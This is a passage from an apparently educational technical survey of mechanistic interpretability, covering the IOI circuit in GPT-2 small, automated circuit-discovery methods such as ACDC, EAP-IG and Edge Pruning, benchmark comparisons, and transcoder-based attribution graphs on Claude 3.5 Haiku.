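All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. After the other two duplicate-token heads were removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For backup head 9.0, removing the head after the best set reported lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is lenient because a head needs to matter only after researchers remove a set of other heads that they choose.

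These three tests check which heads belong in the circuit but provide little evidence about the connections between them. In the comments on the companion post, a co-author later reported a stricter check using causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should not matter. The logit difference kept 50% of its original value when the MLP layers could carry information along any route in the circuit, and 22% when the heads inside the circuit could influence one another only directly.

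### What the account leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads, and the MLP layers ran normally in the tests above. Wang and colleagues separately ablated one MLP layer at a time. This did much harm only for the first layer, whose loss made the model prefer the wrong name. But ablating all the later layers together also made it prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. The later layers therefore jointly do something essential that the circuit does not describe. The gap could be larger in other models. Nanda's list of open problems, published with *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, includes Conmy's observation that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task by combining MLP layers.

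The account also doesn't fully explain what the heads pass to each other. Adding text before both names hardly changed the logit difference (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after), so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two "John"s rather than their absolute positions. Wang and colleagues do not know how the model computes or represents that distance, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also did not have time to check in the weights how the duplicate-token heads recognise a repeat.

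Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict correctly how the model would behave on prompts outside the original templates. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also cannot fully explain the failures, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original prompts. Later studies found that the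 circuit varies with the prompt.

GPT-2 small fails even on some prompts from the original templates, though an average score doesn't show this. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested all of the roughly 9 million prompts that one ordering of the names allows. The model scored the wrong name higher in 1.35% of them, and the errors were concentrated on particular names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object, the average logit difference was only 0.02.

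GPT-2 small's accuracy can also depend on the object in the sentence. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested 300 prompts and found that the model failed on 42 of the 45 that mentioned "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They counted any next word other than the right name as a failure, including words such as "the". Their overall accuracy of 79.7% is therefore not comparable with the 99.3% above, and the failures do not show that the circuit selected the wrong name.

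Wang and colleagues do not report how much work the whole analysis took. They give a time only for the prompts that repeat both names, which one author devised after about an hour's thought. Repeating the search is easier now that the method is known. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed the same path-patching steps and reported the same circuit in a model with more layers than GPT-2 small. The original circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 listed many of its heads and their roles in a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Researchers studying a new behaviour have no such guide, and Conmy and colleagues identified the amount of manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

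## Extracting circuits automatically

The search that produced the IOI circuit was slow but repetitive, so a program can do it. The researcher still sets up the task, and the program returns a list of edges. Some programs remove an edge and rerun the model. Others estimate the effect of removal from a gradient, train a mask that selects edges, or infer the connections from correlations between activations.

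### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the closest to the manual search. It needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt that does not produce the behaviour, and a threshold $\tau$.

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
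3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, keep all the earlier replacements in place, and run the model.
4. If this moves the output distribution further from the full model's by less than $\tau$, drop the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

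where $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the reduced graph's. It is zero when the two agree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.05. If removing one edge changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.037 and ACDC drops the edge. If removing a second edge changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence rises by another 0.080, so the second edge stays.

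Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

Most of the compute goes to running the model once for every edge tested. The errors come from the greedy search, which never revisits an edge. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order of testing. Small losses can also add up, because step 4 compares each removal only with the graph just before it. A thousand removals that each add a loss of 0.009 would all pass a threshold of 0.01 but would add up to a loss of 9.

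Components that work against the right answer cause another problem. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric for the IOI task, ACDC missed the negative name movers because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. The results were also very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, which partly define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name in the IOI prompt with a random name changes the question to how the model prefers the right name over a random one.

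### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate run for each edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, credit the idea to Nanda. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes $v$'s input by $z'_u-z_u$. If $L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, then a first-order approximation to the change in loss is

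$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{T}\,\nabla_v L ,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input on the original prompt. Suppose $u$ writes the vector (1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 2.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.2). The score is (−1)(−0.4) + (0.5)(0.2) = 0.5, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would raise the loss by 0.5.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give every $z_u$ and $z'_u$. One backward pass gives the gradient at every component's input. The program can then score all the edges by multiplication, and the researcher keeps the ones with the largest absolute scores.

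The approximation fails when the gradient at the original prompt poorly predicts how the loss changes further away. For example, an edge might carry a single number $a$, with the loss $L=\max(0,\,1-a)$. If $a$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at $a=2$ is zero and so is the EAP score. With KL divergence as the loss, every edge has this problem, because the divergence between the model and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient on the original prompt is zero everywhere.

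Hanna and colleagues repair this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{T}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts. They use five steps. If $a$ in the example changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. The score is (0 − 2)(−0.4) = 0.8, close to the true change of 1.

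On six narrow tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits of the same size. The gap was largest on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of their heads had no incoming edges, and when the researchers pruned these heads, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP had also given a low score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, and no circuit without that edge did well.

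EAP-IG makes errors too. On the IOI task with the logit difference, circuits based on exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. On another task, naming the category that diamonds belong to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but no circuit based on exact patching did as well. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have reached this score by missing heads that lower the model's performance. EAP-IG also doesn't consistently estimate the size of edge effects better than EAP. Its advantage seems to be in identifying the few dozen most important edges.

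EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of single edges all score each edge with the rest of the model intact, so they can miss edges that compensate for each other. The gradient averaging in EAP-IG does not fix this.

### Learning a mask over all the edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together by treating the choice as a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives

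$$x_i=\sum_{j}\big[\,m_{ji}\,y_j+(1-m_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\,\big],$$

where $y_j$ is $j$'s output in the masked model and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Training adjusts the masks to lower the KL divergence from the full model, and a penalty pushes more and more of them towards zero. At the end, a cut-off turns every mask into 0 or 1.

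Because the masks train together, how useful an edge is depends on which others remain. If either of two edges is enough, removing both raises the loss, which favors keeping one. This method needs more memory because each component receives its own mixture of inputs. The program must therefore store every component's output separately instead of using one shared residual stream.

On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. Different random starting points gave equally faithful circuits that shared only some of their edges.

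Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One prompt contained an instruction and the other contained three worked examples. The method kept 1,041 edges for the instruction prompt, removing 99.97% of the total, and 1,464 for the prompt with examples, removing 99.96%. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors.

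| Edges kept | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit, 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit, 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| The 653 edges in both | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 edges, more than 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other kind of prompt, so the model probably uses some of the same components for both. But the accuracies overstate how closely the circuits match the model. On the instruction prompts, the smaller circuit gave the same answer as the model only 90% of the time. If all the answers were "True" or "False", the circuit was wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of these prompts, and the circuit was right and the model wrong on about 3.6%.

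In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object that all these methods remove an edge by replacing its value with one from another prompt. That value can still contain information about the original prompt, since the two prompts usually share most of their words. When they instead set everything outside a circuit to zero, circuits found by patching fell to near-random accuracy. Their own method, DiscoGP, learns masks over individual weights as well as edges. It trains the masks so that the circuit gives the model's answers and the rest of the model guesses at random.

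Their result shows that circuits found by patching cannot run alone, but not whether they should be able to. Setting the removed parts to zero can push a model outside its normal range, and a circuit that fails there may still describe normal operation correctly. DiscoGP also has an advantage in this test, because it trains its masks with the same kind of removal that the test uses. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect in their benchmark. When they tested circuits by patching, those found by patching scored better than those found by other kinds of ablation.

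### Giving each token position its own edges

Basic automatic methods keep or drop an edge at every token position together. Haklay and colleagues showed that when an edge's effects are summed across positions, effects of opposite sign can cancel. The sum can also overstate an edge's importance. An edge with an effect of 2 at each of eight positions totals 16 and outranks an edge with an effect of 10 at a single position, even if only that position matters to the answer. When Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges by their largest effect at any position instead of the sum, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.6% between different subsets of the data.

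Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. For edges within a position it uses the EAP formula. Edges that cross positions need an extra step, because they run through a head's attention:

1. Replace one key, value or query vector with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Recompute that head's output.
3. Multiply the change in the output by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output.

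In the induction example from the first section, the later head gave position 3 a weight of 0.95 and every other position about 0.006. Replacing the value vector at position 3 would change almost all of the head's output, while the same replacement at another position would barely change it.

To average scores over many prompts, the program must match corresponding positions. "The war" and "The Black Plague" have different lengths but play the same role in a sentence about dates. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" and "start year", and add up the scores within each span. They call the list of spans a schema. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. Its first attempts for Greater-Than put all four digits of the start year into one span. After the researchers gave it a list of the tokens that most affected the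 studied model's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did.

On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones and had orders of magnitude fewer edges. On IOI and a gender-bias task, circuits in Llama-3-8B also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. Schemas written with the extra information worked about as well as human-written ones, and sometimes better. However, the same spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method suits templates better than ordinary text.

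### Regression instead of interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do not intervene in the model at all. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the prompts once, saves the activations, and fits a linear regression that predicts each activation from earlier ones. Let $X$ be a table with one row per activation and one column per prompt, and let $A$ hold the regression coefficients. CircuitLasso looks for

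$$\hat A=\arg\min_A\;\|X-A^{T}X\|^2+\lambda\|A\|_1 ,$$

where only connections from earlier to later components may differ from zero. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients times a constant $\lambda$, and it sets a coefficient to exactly zero if it improves the prediction too little. The coefficients that remain become the edges.

The method needs no corrupted prompts or backward passes. The computation for the regression grows with the square of the number of places in the model where the researcher records activations, so the method saves the most computation when these places are few or the texts are long.

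The weakness is that activations can rise and fall together without one affecting the other. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features in GPT-2 small. These features are directions in the activations, found by a separately trained network, that often match a single concept. The result included an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They consider this edge spurious and think the two just tend to occur in the same sentences. Patching the first feature could have tested this. They describe their coefficients as a linear approximation and warn against reading them as exact causal effects.

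### The cost on the same graph

The table below compares the algorithms on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. The numbers of passes are calculated from the steps of each algorithm for 200 prompts, with Edge Pruning's usual 3,000 training steps of 32 prompts each. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the times and divergences on one H100, for IOI circuits with about 3.4% of the edges. They did not test EAP-IG or CircuitLasso.

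| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to 6.5 million | 0 | 5.2 hours | 0.92 |
| EAP | 400 | 200 | 21 seconds | 3.47 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 1,200 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Edge Pruning | up to 192,000 | 96,000 | 46 minutes | 0.25 |
| CircuitLasso | 200 | 0, plus the regression | – | – |

ACDC and EAP both did worse here than guessing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. When the data was increased to 100,000 prompts, EAP took 3.4 hours and its divergence rose to 3.78, while Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and reached 0.20. Edge Pruning's inventors ran these tests, and they selected EAP's edges by taking the highest scores. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search over the same kind of scores gives more faithful circuits.

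The number of passes for EAP and EAP-IG does not depend on the number of edges, though each pass takes longer in a larger model. For ACDC, the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges. On the Chinchilla-shaped graph, with its roughly 40 million edges, ACDC would need about 1,220 times as many passes as on GPT-2 small. Even if each pass were as fast as in GPT-2 small, the 5.2 hours would become about 265 days.

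### Ranking the methods on a common benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested new methods on their own choice of tasks and metrics, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, fixes the models, prompts and corrupted prompts. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

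MIB measures a circuit's faithfulness as a share of what there is to recover:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of size, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and the line $f=1$, called the circuit-model distance (CMD), rewards circuits that behave like the model. A circuit with $f=1.2$ gains on the first measure for outperforming the model, perhaps because it lacks components that oppose the right answer. On the second measure it is off by 0.2.

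The table shows selected CMD scores, for which lower is better. The last column instead uses a model with a built-in circuit for IOI, and gives the chance that a method ranks a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it. Higher is better there, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science | Built-in circuit |
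|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version by Hanna and colleagues, as the best overall, but its lead over plain EAP is small. Across the eleven model-task combinations tested with both, the CMD averages 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, and most of the difference comes from Qwen on the IOI task. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations repeats its steps for every layer and did worse on the science questions. UGS (uniform gradient sampling), a relative of Edge Pruning, needed too much memory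 for the larger models.

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen, even though it directly measures the effects that EAP only approximates. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. On this evidence, better approximations to single-edge patching won't necessarily produce better circuits.

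*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that relatively few teams entered this competition but that they achieved notable gains. The most effective approaches to finding circuits combined the scores of several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

### Models with a known circuit

A high faithfulness score means that a circuit reproduces the model's output, but not that it contains the right edges. To check the edges, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand are a poor standard, since the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

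One solution is Tracr, a program that compiles specially written code into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy et al. and Bhaskar et al. both used two such models. One computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. ACDC performed poorly on both when it patched in values from corrupted inputs. When it used zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold, and Edge Pruning also recovered both perfectly with zeros. These results suggest that the choice of replacement value can matter as much as the search method.

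InterpBench is a collection of 86 small models with known circuits. Yin and colleagues used 17 of its cases and counted the edges that a method wrongly included or left out:

| Method | Average wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |

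Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast, and their results support this for small models. They did not compare it with learned masks. Between 72% and 81% of the errors of EAP, EAP-IG and the linear CircuitLasso were missed edges, so on these models the methods were more likely to leave out part of the mechanism than to include false connections.

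MIB's results are less encouraging for a model with a built-in circuit, where the best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time. When only a few of the graph's edges belong to the circuit, that rate still puts many false edges ahead of some true ones. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random, although it was the best method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. A method that does well on one kind of test may therefore do badly on the other. Circuits may also be easier to find in models built around a known circuit than in trained ones, because the designers know which connections should matter, while a language model may do the same job in several ways.

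### From a list of edges to an explanation

An extracted circuit for IOI might include an edge from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9, but it would not show what signal the edge carries. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn that. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching step, so after ACDC returns a subgraph, the researcher still has to propose what each part computes and test the proposal.

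Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small region of the CodeLlama-13B circuits, so much work remains after automatic extraction. In that region, a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token just before it. A head in layer 10 then attends from the value after the operator to the operator, and reads what the first head wrote there. Together, they could evaluate an expression such as "True and False".

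The same attention pattern appears when the left-hand side is a long expression in brackets, which the model may not have evaluated yet. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model might guess its value, continue the calculation, and check the guess later. They have not tested this idea. They also say circuits with more than 1,000 edges remain difficult to interpret.

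## Tracing circuits through features and neurons instead of whole heads

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic argue that whole attention heads and MLP layers are too large to be useful units, because one head may handle many concepts. They look for units that each represent one concept, then trace how these units affect one another. Superposition can spread a concept over many neurons, so they train a separate network to find these units instead of using individual neurons.

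### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given a vector $x$, it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ and penalises active features, so most of $f$ is zero for any given token.

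The earlier example of superposition had three concepts in a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the stored vector is (−1, 1.73). An SAE that takes the dot product of this vector with each direction gets −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the second direction by 2 and recovers the vector. Both coordinates of the stored vector are non-zero, so the coordinates alone don't show that only one concept is present.

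An SAE shows what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. To trace a circuit through an MLP layer, a researcher must know how the features before the layer produce the features after it, and the layer's non-linear neurons make this hard to calculate. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer, trained to predict the layer's output from the same input. Each of its features applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the input, so the contributions of earlier features add up within that sum.

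Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains that researchers have to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders at each layer gave a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the simpler graph may leave out part of the real mechanism. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over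 several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

Training the substitute also takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a version with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

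1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the numbers by which it divides the residual stream when normalising it.
2. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. At each layer and position, add an "error node" containing whatever the reconstruction missed.
3. Fix the attention weights and the normalising numbers at their recorded values.
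4. Calculate how much each active feature, token vector and error node adds to the input of every later feature and to the logits.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

After step 3, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The only non-linear operations left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

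$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\,T}\,J_\ell\,e_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which $t$ reads from the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a total weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the target. If the only other active feature contributes −0.5, the target's input is 1.

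To prune the graph, a program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I .$$

Suppose a feature supplies half of the input to the answer's logit, and a token supplies 40% of that feature's input. The token's influence through the feature is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the token also supplies 10% of the logit's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which usually leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500.

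Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. That is about as many edges as the whole graph of GPT-2 small has when its nodes are heads and MLP layers. Smaller units are useful because a researcher can often say what a node represents, but they don't make the graph smaller.

Unlike activation patching, the method needs no second prompt, so researchers can use it without first guessing which distinction matters. But each graph describes only one prompt, while the IOI circuit was meant to cover a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to find connections that hold for all prompts by multiplying the features' reading and writing vectors. Many of the largest weights joined features that never activate together, so those connections have no effect in practice. Weighting connections by how often their features activate together removed many of these,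 but it can also hide cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

### An example: from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

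The graph contained evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit of "Austin". In the shortcut, Dallas features connected directly to Austin features. A separate late feature lowered the logit of "Austin", much as the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit in the IOI circuit.

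Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

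They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Replacing Texas with places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

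Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Any changes in features before that layer must therefore match the direct effects in the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. They also say that even their successful examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

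The table gives measurements for the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, one for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other for a small research model with 18 layers.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors build up when the transcoder replaces all the MLP layers at once, without error nodes. With this replacement, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

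Error nodes make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced through features back to the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders at each layer, only 37% could be traced back to the prompt.

A graph can leave out the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalisation of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

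Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. They found none, because different features covered different contexts. Larger transcoders made this problem worse. Grouping the features by hand can help on one prompt, but it makes mechanisms harder to compare across prompts.

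A graph of active features also leaves out features the model has suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and a made-up "Michael Batkin".

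The graphs predict some interventions well. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. But the altered model's predictions were much less accurate many layers after an intervention, especially for the size of an effect. Attribution graphs are therefore most useful for generating hypotheses to test on the original model.

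### Explaining where heads attend

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the key step in an induction circuit, matching the current word with the one before "Sally". The researchers acknowledge that earlier methods could explain this step. They also found many prompts for which the graphs were essentially useless because they didn't explain why heads attended where they did.

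Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by dividing a head's attention score among pairs of features. An SAE writes the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $v_m$ multiplied by their activations, plus a constant and an error. Leaving out the terms with a constant or an error, the score $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ for a head at position $i$ reading from position $j$ becomes

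$$s_{ij}=\sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\;v_m^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\,v_n .$$

Suppose an "aunt or uncle" feature at the current position has an activation of 2, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" has an activation of 3. If the weight between them is 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

The researchers also need to know which heads carry each connection in the graph. With cross-layer transcoders, two features several layers apart can communicate through many sequences of heads. If each layer has 64 heads and the information can also stay in the residual stream, there are 65³, or about 275,000, possible routes through three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. A head $h$ then contributes to the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ in proportion to

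$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^{T}W_O^{h}W_V^{h}v_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ij},$$

where $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position $i$ to the source's position $j$. The price is that contributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, which was the main reason for using transcoders.

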